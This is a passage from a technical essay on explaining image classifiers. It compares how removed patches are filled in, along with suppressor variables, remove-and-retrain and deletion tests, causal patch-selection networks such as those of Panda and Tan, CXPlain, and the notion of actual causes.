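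Rozenfeld considers this a practical difficulty, due to sparse data or poor extrapolation, rather than a conceptual flaw. That seems right, but for photographs this difficulty is most of the problem. Shuffling one column in a table of customer records creates some impossible rows, whereas pasting a piece of one photograph into another nearly always creates an image that looks wrong.

Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22, because conditional fill-in has its own problems. It needs a different distribution for every set of visible features, and 49 patches have about 563 trillion subsets, so in practice it requires training a model of the images and trusting it. The credit also depends on how many redundant features there are. Suppose patches A and B are independent, each white half the time, and the model outputs 1 only if both are white. In an all-white image, A and B each get 0.375.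 If a third patch that always copies B is added, A's credit rises to 0.417 and B's falls to 0.167, although the output is the same on every real image. Dividing a plain area of a picture into more patches could therefore change the credit of all the other patches.

Another reply is that people may want to know about indirect influence. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Marginal Shapley values give the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that both reach 13 degrees, even though 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The season affects the prediction indirectly, through the temperature, and a marginal fill-in can only show direct effects. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, where a lender's model may rely on a proxy for a sensitive attribute.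 An auditor could reasonably want the explanation to give the sensitive attribute some of the credit.

This reply is weaker for image patches than for seasons and temperatures. Heskes and colleagues want interventions that follow the real causal graph, and they don't defend conditional fill-in either. When two features only share a common cause, as two patches showing parts of the same dog do, setting one has no effect on the other, so their method gives the same answer as marginal fill-in. How much a region reveals about the output is still a legitimate question, but mutual information already measures that.

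### Pixels that only cancel noise

A classifier can also depend on pixels that have no association with the class at all. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) start from an example with a label $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$, and an unrelated disturbance $\eta$:

$$x_1=z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta,\qquad x_1-x_2=z.$$

The second feature contains no information about the label by itself, but subtracting it from the first recovers the label perfectly. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In a picture, $x_1$ could be the brightness of an object, which depends on the object and the lamp, and $x_2$ could be the brightness of a bare wall under the same lamp.

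To score the two patches, let $\eta$ also be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the classifier output "A" if $x_1-x_2$ is positive and "B" otherwise.

| Patch | Mutual information | Conditional mutual information | Causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, $x_1$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.21 |
| Wall, $x_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The object patch is 2, 0 or −2. When it is 2 or −2, the output doesn't depend on the wall. When it is 0, which happens half the time, the wall decides the output, and cutting the wall's connection makes both answers equally likely. The wall therefore has a causal strength of half a bit. Its mutual information is zero at $k=1$, but L2X would include it at $k=2$ because the two patches together provide a full bit of information about the output.

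Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that calling the wall important is misleading. They propose a test called the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature non-zero importance only if the feature is associated with the target. Gradients, Shapley values, LIME (a method that switches regions on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs) and many other methods fail this test. A radiologist may reject a model that works well because an explanation highlights tissue unrelated to cancer. Similarly, high importance for a protected attribute could mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other features. Haufe and colleagues suggest that lighting, weather and objects in front of the target could be suppressors in images.

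The effect can be large. In a version with Gaussian noise, Wilming and colleagues derive how much shuffling one feature across the data, a marginal fill-in, raises the squared error. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the error rises by 1.91 for the informative feature and 0.51 for the suppressor. Under other settings, the suppressor's weight in the model is more than twice that of the informative feature. Conditional fill-in doesn't reliably solve the problem. Given the suppressor alone, the model's average output doesn't vary with its value, as their test requires, but conditional Shapley values still credit the suppressor because they also include what it adds once the other feature is known.

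I think the choice of region depends mainly on what change someone imagines. Turning up the lamp brightens the object and the wall together, so the output stays the same, and in this sense the classifier is insensitive to lighting. Painting only the wall patch in the image file changes the output in half of all cases, so the wall belongs in an explanation of which pixels the output depends on. This doesn't mean that walls have something to do with the class. A correct causal selection can therefore include the background even when the classifier is behaving sensibly, which matters for any test that rewards explanations for covering the object.

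### How classifiers react to blank regions

The worry about unnatural inputs is justified, at least for convolutional networks. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from ImageNet photographs by painting them black. A standard network, ResNet-50, then classified a picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. When half of each image was blacked out at random, the network's predictions across the data set were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Once a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to what remained. They changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first, so the black squares themselves probably caused much of the change.

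Filling the removed region with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels had similar effects. Blurring it did less damage, but some of that improvement may come from information the blur left in, since Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the class by eye after blurring an entire image.

The fill colour also affects which region is selected. In one test, LIME was run on 10,000 images with eight fill colours, and the top patches were compared for each of the 28 pairs of colours. For ResNet-50, the selections overlapped little more than random ones would. Switching from black to red could therefore give an almost entirely different explanation of the same output. Masking LIME's top patches changed the classification no faster than masking random patches.

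Vision transformers allow a method to remove parts of an image without replacing them. These networks cut an image into patches and convert each into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. They can process any number of tokens, so a method can simply drop some. When tokens were dropped in tests, the transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one, and the patches LIME chose clearly beat random ones. Strictly, dropping tokens corresponds to neither the marginal nor the conditional question, because no pixel takes a new value. People who can only submit complete images also can't use it.

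### Generated content

Chang and colleagues tried to keep the filled-in images realistic. Their method, FIDO, learns a separate probability of keeping each pixel and looks for the smallest region that preserves the class when something else fills the rest. They also searched for the smallest region whose removal destroys the class, but this produced more stray marks. ImageNet has 999 other classes, so a change can easily push an image towards one of them by accident.

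The same search was run with six ways of filling in the removed pixels. Three were simple, and three used the surrounding pixels. Those three were a local average and two networks trained to complete images, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a generative adversarial network (GAN). The table gives results for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and lower is better in both columns. The box error is the share of images where a box around the selected pixels failed to match a box drawn by a person. The saliency metric is lower when the box is small and its contents, cropped and enlarged, still get the original class.

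| Fill-in | Box error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colour | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN had the best score on the saliency metric but the worst box error. Its saliency score was better than the human boxes' 0.392, so its regions were more concentrated than the boxes, which surround whole objects. A concentrated selection, such as one that covers only a bird's head, gets a poor box error because it doesn't match the box around the whole bird. Chang and colleagues consider the boxes a poor standard, and the baselines support this view, since a box in the centre of every image had an error of 46.9%, lower than five of the six fill-ins. On a smaller set of 1,971 images, the GAN also put the smallest share of its selection outside the human box.

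These small regions don't necessarily show that the classifier needs few pixels. If a generator can infer the rest of a bird from its head, keeping the head is enough to get the bird back, so the selection reflects what the generator has learned as well as what the classifier uses. Conditional fill-in has the same weakness with ignored features. Even a generator that adds only plausible background can be too restrictive. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) argues that generative fill-ins constrain the result too strongly, and combines FIDO's search with a different kind of synthetic replacement.

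Image generators have improved a great deal, and *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) describes medical studies that replace lesions with realistic healthy tissue. This tests how the classifier's output would change if the tissue were healthy, which is useful to a doctor but narrower than conditional removal. Sampling the removed pixels conditional on the rest of the image would sometimes put the lesion back, because the surrounding tissue often suggests that one is there.

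### Retraining after removal

Another way to handle unnatural inputs is to train a network on them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposes ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance and replaces the top share with the average colour. It then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy, with lower accuracy indicating a better ranking.

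A control experiment shows how much retraining matters. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet images correctly. When 90% of the pixels were removed at random, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. The original network therefore failed even though most of the information needed for classification remained.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three data sets, training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients and two related methods did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse, although they had appeared to work without retraining. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient maps, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

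ROAR measures how well the remaining pixels predict the true label. It is therefore close to the conditional score, but uses the label instead of the classifier's output, and it has the same difficulty with redundant evidence. It also tests a new network, and the original may have relied on pixels that the new one doesn't need. EVAL-X shares this limitation, although it needs only one network for all the methods.

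The shape of the removed region also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each bird picture without consulting any model. The retrained network got 71.0% right when they removed scattered pixels, but only 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle. As with Vandenhirtz and Vogt's grid, scattered gaps leave the bird recognisable, while a rectangle can hide it completely.

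A method can improve its ROAR score just by blurring its maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several methods and baselines, which can't add any information about the model. Accuracy fell in 76 of 81 comparisons, which ROAR counts as a better score. Scores on ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such problems, improved in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported something similar on CIFAR-10, where smoothing its own maps made them score about as well as Grad-CAM's. ROAR is therefore a doubtful way to compare a method that selects compact patches with one that selects scattered pixels.

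### Deletion and insertion tests

Most comparisons skip the retraining because it takes a lot of computation. A deletion test removes pixels from the original image in order of importance and records how fast the probability of the class falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) ran both tests on 500 ImageNet images, with the pixels divided into 50 equal groups. Its masks overtook a standard occlusion method only after about 20% of the pixels had been removed or added, so which method looks better depends on where the comparison stops.

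Which method ranks first can also depend on what replaces the removed pixels. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) compared black and blurred replacements and found that black favours Grad-CAM, which it attributes to the artificial edges around the black areas. Grad-CAM's advantage disappeared with blur. The paper considers blur fairer, although blur leaves some of the region's content in place. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which studied detectors of AI-generated pictures, found that switching from blur to the average colour changed the order of the methods. The order also changed on a matched set of images, so the change came from the replacement and not the choice of images.

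These 2026 studies hold the explanations fixed and change the fill-in used in the test, while Jain and colleagues' experiment with eight colours changed the fill-in used to produce the explanation. The fill-in can affect both the explanation and its test score in the same experiment. Chang and colleagues scored their GAN-based selections partly with a deletion test that used the same GAN, and acknowledged that this might favour those selections. Selections made with a local average or a VAE also beat those made with the simple fill-ins on that test, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from matching the generator. A causal selector that is both trained and tested with black patches needs the same kind of check.

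## Training a network to select causally important patches

Panda and colleagues' causal selector needs this check because they used black patches both to train it and to test it. Like L2X's selector, it is a network that scores every patch of an image in one pass, but they trained it to select the patches with the greatest causal strength. They expected these patches to be sparse and to show what distinguishes one class from the other.

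### From causal strength to a training loss

The derivation assumes that pixels depend only on other pixels in the same patch. The causal strength of a fixed set is then $I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)$, which Panda and colleagues state as a lemma extending the work of Janzing and colleagues. For a fixed classifier, maximising it means leaving an observer of the rest as uncertain as possible about the output:

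$$\max_S H(Y\mid X_R)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\min_S\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y\mid X_R)\big].$$

Nobody can compute $P(Y\mid X_R)$ for a real classifier. Panda and colleagues set the pixels in $S$ to zero, run the classifier $F$ on the result and use its output instead. To choose patches they borrow L2X's Gumbel-softmax sampling, but their selector samples the $d-k$ patches to keep, and the explanation is whatever it leaves out. The final loss is

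$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\Big[\sum_y F_y(X)\,\log F_y\big(Z(\theta,\zeta)\odot X\big)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters, $\zeta$ for the random draws, and $Z$ is close to 1 on kept patches and close to 0 on removed ones.

L2X maximises an expression of the same form, but its masked image contains $S$ instead of $R$, and that image goes to a separately trained predictor instead of the classifier. Panda and colleagues describe their method as using only the classifier's output probabilities, which is true after training. During training, though, their selector affects the loss only through the masked image, so the gradient has to pass back through the classifier to reach the selector's weights. L2X doesn't need access to the classifier's gradients because its gradient passes through the predictor.

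The sampling may also remove more patches than $k$ suggests. L2X draws patches independently, so it can draw the same patch more than once. This matters little for four draws, but a selector meant to keep 45 of 49 patches makes 45 draws, which cover at most about 30 different patches on average. If Panda and colleagues use the scheme unchanged, a typical training image loses the four patches that the selector never keeps and about 16 others at random. This differs from what the derivation describes, but it might help, because the random removals take away some of the redundant evidence that would otherwise hide a patch's effect.

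### What the zeroed image changes

$P(Y\mid x_R)$ is the average output over all images that share the same rest, while the zeroed image gives the output for a single picture with black holes in it. This substitution changes the method more than any other step. Adding a term that doesn't depend on the selection turns the loss for one image (with its sign reversed) into

$$D\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x_R,0)\big)=\sum_y F_y(x)\log_2\frac{F_y(x)}{F_y(x_R,0)},$$

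where $(x_R,0)$ is the image with $S$ blacked out. This is the single-image causal score from earlier, with black as the fill-in. In effect it is a deletion test, because it measures how far the output moves when the selected patches go black.

The same formula follows directly from the definition of causal strength if the cut connections receive a zero instead of a random draw. This derivation doesn't need independent patches or conditional mutual information, so the independence assumption, which looks like the most doubtful one in the original derivation, doesn't affect what the selector learns.

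When patches are correlated, conditional mutual information can favour a patch that the classifier ignores. The substitution even corrects this fault, because blacking out an ignored patch does not change the classifier's output, so the trained loss gives that patch no credit. The loss also gives no credit to areas that are already black, such as the gap on the left of a 3, which is the usual drawback of a black fill-in.

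The approximation also errs in an awkward direction. For a fixed set,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{F_Y(X_R,0)}\Big]=H(Y\mid X_R)+\mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(P(Y\mid X_R)\,\|\,F(X_R,0)\big)\Big].$$

The last term can't be negative, so the selector maximises an upper bound on the entropy in the derivation. A poor approximation therefore raises the score, whereas in L2X, which maximises a lower bound, it can only lower the score. The selector can get a high score by removing evidence, or by creating black shapes that the classifier mistakes for something else, as when ResNet-50 classified photographs with black squares as crossword puzzles.

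The gap between the two quantities can be large. With two classes, $H(Y\mid X_R)$ is at most 1 bit. But if the classifier gives "8" a probability of 0.98, and blacking out the selected patches lowers it to 0.10, the selector's score for that image is 3.26 bits. The loss therefore rewards a confident switch to the other class most, although the goal of the derivation is to make an observer uncertain.

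Querying the original classifier avoids encoding because no predictor is trained alongside the selector. But Jethani and colleagues point out that filling the removed patches with a default value gives the classifier inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Removing patches in training, keeping them in the test

The training loss tests whether $S$ is necessary by blacking out $S$ and keeping the rest of the image, while post-hoc accuracy tests whether $S$ is sufficient by keeping $S$ and blacking out the rest. A set can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a classifier outputs "8" only when both arcs on the left of the digit are visible. Blacking out one arc changes the output to "3", so that arc alone satisfies the training loss. But the classifier would not output "8" for an image of that arc alone on a black background.

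Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, made the same distinction with a photograph of several seals. The smallest region that kept the classifier over 90% confident showed parts of one seal's face, including the whiskers. The smallest region whose removal prevented a confident classification was much larger, since any seal left in the picture would have been enough. They wanted a region that did well on both tests, so the network they trained to produce masks had a loss with a term for each:

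$$-\log f_c(\text{region kept})+\lambda_3\,f_c(\text{region removed})^{\lambda_4},$$

plus penalties on the size and roughness of the mask. Here $f_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. They had found that a mask made of zeros can carry a faint pattern, almost invisible to a person, that destroys a correct classification. To make such tricks harder, they filled the gaps with a blurred copy of the image half of the time and with a random colour plus noise otherwise. Panda and colleagues use only zeros, although whole 4 by 4 patches leave much less room for fine patterns than single pixels do.

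In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) trained masking networks on ImageNet with a keep term, a remove term or both. When the classifier was fixed, as it must be to explain that classifier, the networks trained only to remove evidence did extremely poorly. Networks trained with both terms did best.

Phang and colleagues also compared two remove terms, one that maximises the entropy of the output and one that minimises the probability of the original class. Panda and colleagues' derivation starts from the first and ends close to the second. With a keep term added and the classifier fixed, the localisation error was 35.7% for maximising entropy and 38.0% for minimising the class probability. Localisation error is based on comparing the masks with boxes drawn by people, so it is only indirect evidence about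 what the classifier uses.

### Results on three pairs of classes

Panda and colleagues tested the method on 3s and 8s from MNIST, T-shirts and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, and birds and trucks from CIFAR-10. The classifiers were small convolutional networks with test accuracies of 99.7%, 99.9% and 94%. Both L2X and the causal method used a three-layer selector, and L2X's predictor had the same architecture as the classifier. The table gives post-hoc accuracy in per cent, with the mean and standard deviation over five runs for the two trained selectors.

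| Classes and size of set | Causal selector | L2X | Grad-CAM | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8, 4 patches | 95.3 ± 0.6 | 94.2 ± 0.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 |
| 3 or 8, 6 patches | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 97.0 ± 0.4 | 83.2 | 92.3 |
| 3 or 8, 8 patches | 98.5 ± 0.5 | 98.1 ± 0.3 | 84.4 | 95.8 |
| T-shirt or boot, 4 patches | 91.0 ± 2.2 | 88.5 ± 2.6 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| T-shirt or boot, 6 patches | 95.6 ± 1.4 | 96.3 ± 0.6 | 63.6 | 83.1 |
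| T-shirt or boot, 8 patches | 97.8 ± 0.5 | 97.0 ± 1.3 | 67.9 | 92.7 |
| Bird or truck, 20% of pixels | 60.0 ± 6.0 | 51.0 ± 13.0 | 58.0 | 55.1 |
| Bird or truck, 30% of pixels | 72.0 ± 5.0 | 60.0 ± 1.0 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
| Bird or truck, 40% of pixels | 78.0 ± 3.0 | 66.0 ± 1.0 | 71.0 | 61.0 |

The causal selector has the highest mean in every row except clothes with six patches, where L2X does. On the digits and clothes, most of the differences between these two are about as large as the variation between runs. With four patches, the causal selector's lead on the digits is 1.1 points, or about one image in 90. Chen and colleagues, using their own classifier and training, reported 95.8% for L2X on the same task, which is higher than both figures in the first row. Training details therefore seem to matter at least as much as the choice between a causal and a correlational score.

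The causal method's lead is clear on birds and trucks with 30% or 40% of the pixels, at 12 points. Both trained selectors also do worst on these images. With two classes, even an empty selection would get about 50%, so 60% agreement from a fifth of the image is a weak explanation. L2X's mean of 51% with a spread of 13 points means that at least one of its five runs did worse than guessing. L2X may have trained badly on these images because it has to learn a predictor for photographs from scratch, while the causal method uses the finished classifier.

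The causal selector is trained on removal, so its advantage over L2X on a test of sufficiency is still surprising. One likely reason is that the test uses the same classifier and the same black fill-in as the causal selector's training. L2X is trained against a substitute for the classifier and is evaluated with the real one only in the test.

The two-class design may also make the test easier. The classifier assigns even a blank image to a class, say "3". For most pictures of a 3, keeping any few strokes on a black background would then be enough to preserve the answer. The removal loss would be harder to satisfy for these pictures, because blacking out enough of a 3 makes the classifier answer "3". Separate scores for each class would show whether this happens, but Panda and colleagues report only the combined figures.

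### An average causal effect measured against random patches

Panda and colleagues' other measure is what they call the average causal effect. For one image it is

$$P(y\mid x_S)-P(y\mid x_{\text{random}}),$$

where $x_S$ shows only the selected patches and $x_{\text{random}}$ shows the same number of patches chosen at random from the same image. Everything else is black in both. They average this difference over the validation images.

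The textbook quantity compares two values of the same input. Moraffah, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning*, describe a version for neural networks that sets one input to a value $\alpha$, averages the output and subtracts a baseline with no intervention:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\mid do(x_i=\alpha)\big]-\text{baseline}.$$

For a patch, this is the change in the average output when that patch is painted white in every image and the other patches vary as usual. Panda and colleagues instead compare two selections of patches from the same image, each with its original contents. Their method intervenes on the image by blacking out the other patches, but it measures how much better one selection is than an arbitrary one. If zebra stripes filled an entire photograph, any four patches might do as well as any others, and the score would be zero however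 strongly the stripes affected the output.

For a given data set and $k$, the random term has the same expected value for every method, so it cancels in comparisons between methods. The ranking then depends only on the average probability that the classifier gives to $y$ given the selected patches. This makes the measure a version of post-hoc accuracy that accounts for confidence. On the digits with four patches, the causal selector scored 0.351 and L2X 0.318, so the probability given to $y$ was on average 3.3 percentage points higher with the causal selection.

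The causal selector had the highest mean in all nine cases, including the one where L2X had higher post-hoc accuracy (0.193 against 0.173). On birds and trucks, its scores were 0.078, 0.130 and 0.153 as the selection grew, and L2X's were −0.017, 0.080 and 0.101. Panda and colleagues take these results as verifying that their method selects causal features. The results show that the selected patches indicate the class better than the other methods' patches when everything else is black. This is again a test of sufficiency, although the selector was trained on the effect of removing patches.

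On the clothes, the classifier did better with random patches than with Grad-CAM's, which scored −0.113, −0.159 and −0.196. The gradient map was also slightly worse than random on clothes with four patches and on birds and trucks with 40% of the pixels. These two baselines are therefore easy to beat in these cases. Panda and colleagues don't report the post-hoc accuracy of random patches, which would have made this easier to see.

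### Estimating the conditional score from a batch of images

*Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* keeps the goal of maximising $I(X_S;Y\mid X_R)$ but justifies and estimates it differently. Tan starts from information flow, in the version that sets the rest of the image by intervention, and proves that

$$I(X_S\to Y\mid do(X_R))=I(X_S;Y\mid X_R).$$

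The proof has to replace $P(x_S\mid do(x_R))$ with $P(x_S\mid x_R)$, which assumes that setting the remaining patches $R$ gives the same distribution for $S$ as observing them. The same proposition and proof appear in an appendix to *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, where the variables are numbers that a generative model draws independently, so the step is valid. Tan applies the proposition to patches of real images, where $S$ and $R$ are usually dependent because one object determines the contents of both.

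Information flow and conditional mutual information differ in the noisy-copy example with a 10% error rate. If a common cause gives A and B their colours, setting B gives no information about A, so the information flow from A is 1 bit, but its conditional mutual information is only 0.469 bits.

To estimate the conditional score, Tan uses a measure of entropy that needs no model of the images. Take a batch of $M$ images and compute the similarity of every pair,

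$$K_{ij}=\exp\Big(-\frac{\|x_i-x_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big),$$

which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. Dividing the table of similarities by its trace (here $M$) gives a matrix $A$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_M$ that add up to 1. The matrix-based Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$H_\alpha(A)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_{i=1}^{M}\lambda_i^{\alpha}.$$

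Two identical images have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and an entropy of 0 bits, while two completely different images have eigenvalues of 1/2 each and an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy therefore roughly indicates how many distinct images the batch contains. Tan sets $\alpha=1.01$ because the formula approaches ordinary entropy as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

For the joint entropy of several variables, one multiplies their similarity tables entry by entry (written $\circ$) and rescales the result. With separate tables for the selected patches, the rest and the classifier's outputs, the estimate is

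$$\hat I=H_\alpha(K_Y\circ K_R)+H_\alpha(K_S\circ K_R)-H_\alpha(K_R)-H_\alpha(K_S\circ K_Y\circ K_R).$$

The selector can learn from this by following gradients, without a second network. Computing the eigenvalues takes time proportional to $M^3$, so doubling the batch makes this step take eight times as long. For future work, Tan suggests an approximation whose running time would grow more slowly than $M^2$.

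The result depends heavily on the width $\sigma$, as two extreme cases show. If $\sigma$ is so small that no two images have a similar rest, $K_R$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All four terms then equal $\log_2 M$ and the estimate is zero for every selection. If $\sigma$ is so large that every rest looks alike, $K_R$ contains only ones and drops out, leaving

$$H_\alpha(K_S)+H_\alpha(K_Y)-H_\alpha(K_S\circ K_Y),$$

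which estimates plain mutual information, L2X's criterion. Tan sets $\sigma$ to the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbours, which avoids both extremes. But with 45 of 49 patches in the rest, the setting could easily decide how causal or correlational the selector's score is in practice.

The estimator also uses only the original images and the classifier's outputs for them. Without outputs for altered images, its causal interpretation depends entirely on the independence assumption. Running the classifier on Panda and colleagues' zeroed image gives a much cruder estimate of $P(Y\mid X_R)$, but it does test what the classifier responds to.

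### Tan's results

Tan extended the comparison from three pairs of classes to 14. The new pairs include 1s and 7s, 4s and 9s, T-shirts and pullovers, trousers and dresses, and deer and horses. Tan also added INVASE to the baselines and measured only post-hoc accuracy, over five runs. Tan's method had the highest mean accuracy for all 42 combinations of class pair and set size, and INVASE was second in each.

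The margins over INVASE were 0.2 to 0.8 points on the digits, 0.5 to 1.4 on the clothes and 1.7 to 3.5 on the photographs. With 20% of the pixels, agreement on the four pairs of photographs was between 60.8% and 64.1%, so the additional pairs leave the earlier findings on CIFAR-10 largely unchanged.

Tan marks many of the gains over L2X as statistically significant. For T-shirts and boots with four patches, Tan's method scored 91.4 ± 2.1 and L2X scored 88.7 ± 2.5, a difference marked as $p<0.001$. An ordinary t-test on those means and spreads, with five runs each, gives a $p$ of about 0.1. The marks must come from a different test, perhaps one that pairs the runs or counts individual images. The order of the methods barely changes across 14 pairs of classes, which is more persuasive evidence, although pairs from the same data set share much of their set-up.

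An ablation on 3s and 8s varied the order $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 5. Tan concludes that the method consistently outperforms INVASE over a wide range, especially between 0.5 and 2. The figures support a narrower claim:

| Method | 4 patches | 6 patches | 8 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, $\alpha=0.5$ | 94.7 | 97.1 | 98.1 |
| Tan, $\alpha=1.01$ | 95.1 | 97.4 | 98.4 |
| Tan, $\alpha=1.5$ | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.2 |
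| Tan, $\alpha=2$ | 94.5 | 97.0 | 97.8 |
| Tan, $\alpha=2.5$ | 94.2 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Tan, $\alpha=5$ | 92.9 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| INVASE | 94.5 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

The method beats INVASE at all three sizes only when $\alpha=1.01$. When $\alpha$ is 2.5 or higher, it scores below INVASE at every size, and at 5 it also falls below L2X, which scored 94.0%, 96.7% and 97.9%. The recommended value works well, but the lead over INVASE is small enough that changing this one setting can reverse it.

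Tan cites Panda and colleagues but doesn't include their method in the comparison. The two papers share three pairs of classes, and their scores on these differ by at most 1.1 points across nine cases. Panda and colleagues' scores are slightly higher on the digits, and Tan's are slightly higher on the clothes and photographs. Since the classifiers and runs differ, these gaps don't show that either method is better. Post-hoc accuracy therefore gives no evidence that the more elaborate estimator improves the selections.

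### CXPlain

Learned causal explanations are older than either paper. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, remove one patch at a time and record how much the classifier's loss rises. For an image with true label $y$, the contribution of patch $i$ and its share of the total are

$$\Delta_i=\mathcal{L}\big(y,F(x\text{ without }i)\big)-\mathcal{L}\big(y,F(x)\big),\qquad \omega_i=\frac{\Delta_i}{\sum_j\Delta_j}.$$

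A second network then learns to predict these shares from the image alone. The idea comes from the economist Clive Granger, who defined a cause as something whose omission makes the effect harder to predict. This definition is risky for real-world data, where a relevant variable may be missing. However, Schwab and Karlen point out that a classifier's inputs always precede its output, and that nothing else influences that output.

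The method needs no gradients from the classifier. With a grid of 49 patches, it would need 50 queries for each of the 11,982 training images of 3s and 8s. That is about 600,000 queries, which would take ten minutes at a thousand queries a second.

CXPlain scores each patch separately, so it assigns no importance to either of two patches when either alone would be enough. Its loss also depends on the true label, so if the classifier mistakes an 8 for a 3, a patch that pushed it towards "3" has a negative contribution, even though that patch helps explain the output. Schwab and Karlen say that their scores are causal only in the sense that they measure how much an input improved the model's predictions.

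Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain by deleting pixels, which matches how it was trained. On 100 images each of 3s and 8s and of gorillas and zebras, they masked the top 10% or 30% of the pixels and measured the fall in the classifier's log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. CXPlain was competitive with DeepSHAP, the best rival on the digits, and significantly better than LIME on the photographs. They also trained several copies of CXPlain on resampled data to measure how much the copies disagreed. Even with only five copies, the disagreement correlated with errors in the pixel ranking. Neither of the later selectors comes with such an estimate of uncertainty.

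### Comparisons that are still missing

Panda and colleagues don't report a deletion score, so their results omit the quantity that their selector is trained to maximise. CXPlain would have been a natural baseline on that test, and Dabkowski and Gal's masking network on both tests, but neither paper includes either method.

The causal selector and L2X also differ both in whether the selected patches are removed or kept and in whether the original classifier or a trained predictor scores the result. A selector trained to keep $S$, with the other patches blacked out and the original classifier scoring the result, would differ from the causal selector only in the criterion. If it matched or beat the causal selector on post-hoc accuracy, the advantage over L2X would come from using the original classifier, not from the causal criterion.

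Following EVAL-X, one could train a predictor on randomly masked images, with the classifier's outputs as its targets. This predictor would approximate $P(Y\mid X_R)$ much more faithfully than a single image with the removed patches set to zero. The masks should remove about four patches at a time, since the usual method of masking each patch with probability one half would remove about half the image. A selector trained with this predictor would optimize the conditional score that Panda and colleagues derived, and comparing it with their selector would show how much of their result comes from filling the removed patches with black.

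For small images, an exhaustive search can show how close the selector's single pass comes to each image's maximum deletion score. With a black fill-in, the score takes one query per set, so trying every set of four patches on a hundred images would take about six hours at a thousand queries a second.

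## Searching one image for sufficient and necessary pixels

An exhaustive search for the patches with the highest deletion score uses only the classifier and one image. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, build a whole causal approach on that basis, with no selector to train and no distribution over images. They give each pixel $i$ a switch $v_i$. When the switch is 1 the pixel keeps its original value, and when it is 0 the pixel takes a fixed mask value. The outcome is

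$$O(v)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_y F_y(v\odot x)=\arg\max_y F_y(x)\Big],$$

where $v\odot x$ is the image with the switched-off pixels masked. $O$ is 1 if the top class stays the same and 0 if it changes. If a selector chooses the switches for each image, the average of $O$ over the test images is its post-hoc accuracy.

### Actual causes

Causal strength measures how much a patch affects the output across a population of images. An actual cause is something that made a difference in one particular case. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use a definition that Halpern developed from earlier work with Judea Pearl. A set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome under these conditions:

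- The facts and the outcome both occurred.
- Changing the facts would have prevented the outcome, possibly while holding some other facts as they actually were.
- No smaller part of the set meets the condition about change.

Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down. Removing only one match doesn't prevent the fire, so neither match is an actual cause by itself, but the pair is. The clause about holding other facts fixed handles cases where a backup would have produced the same effect. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But Billy's rock never actually hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed, the bottle stays intact without Suzy's throw, so her throw is an actual cause.

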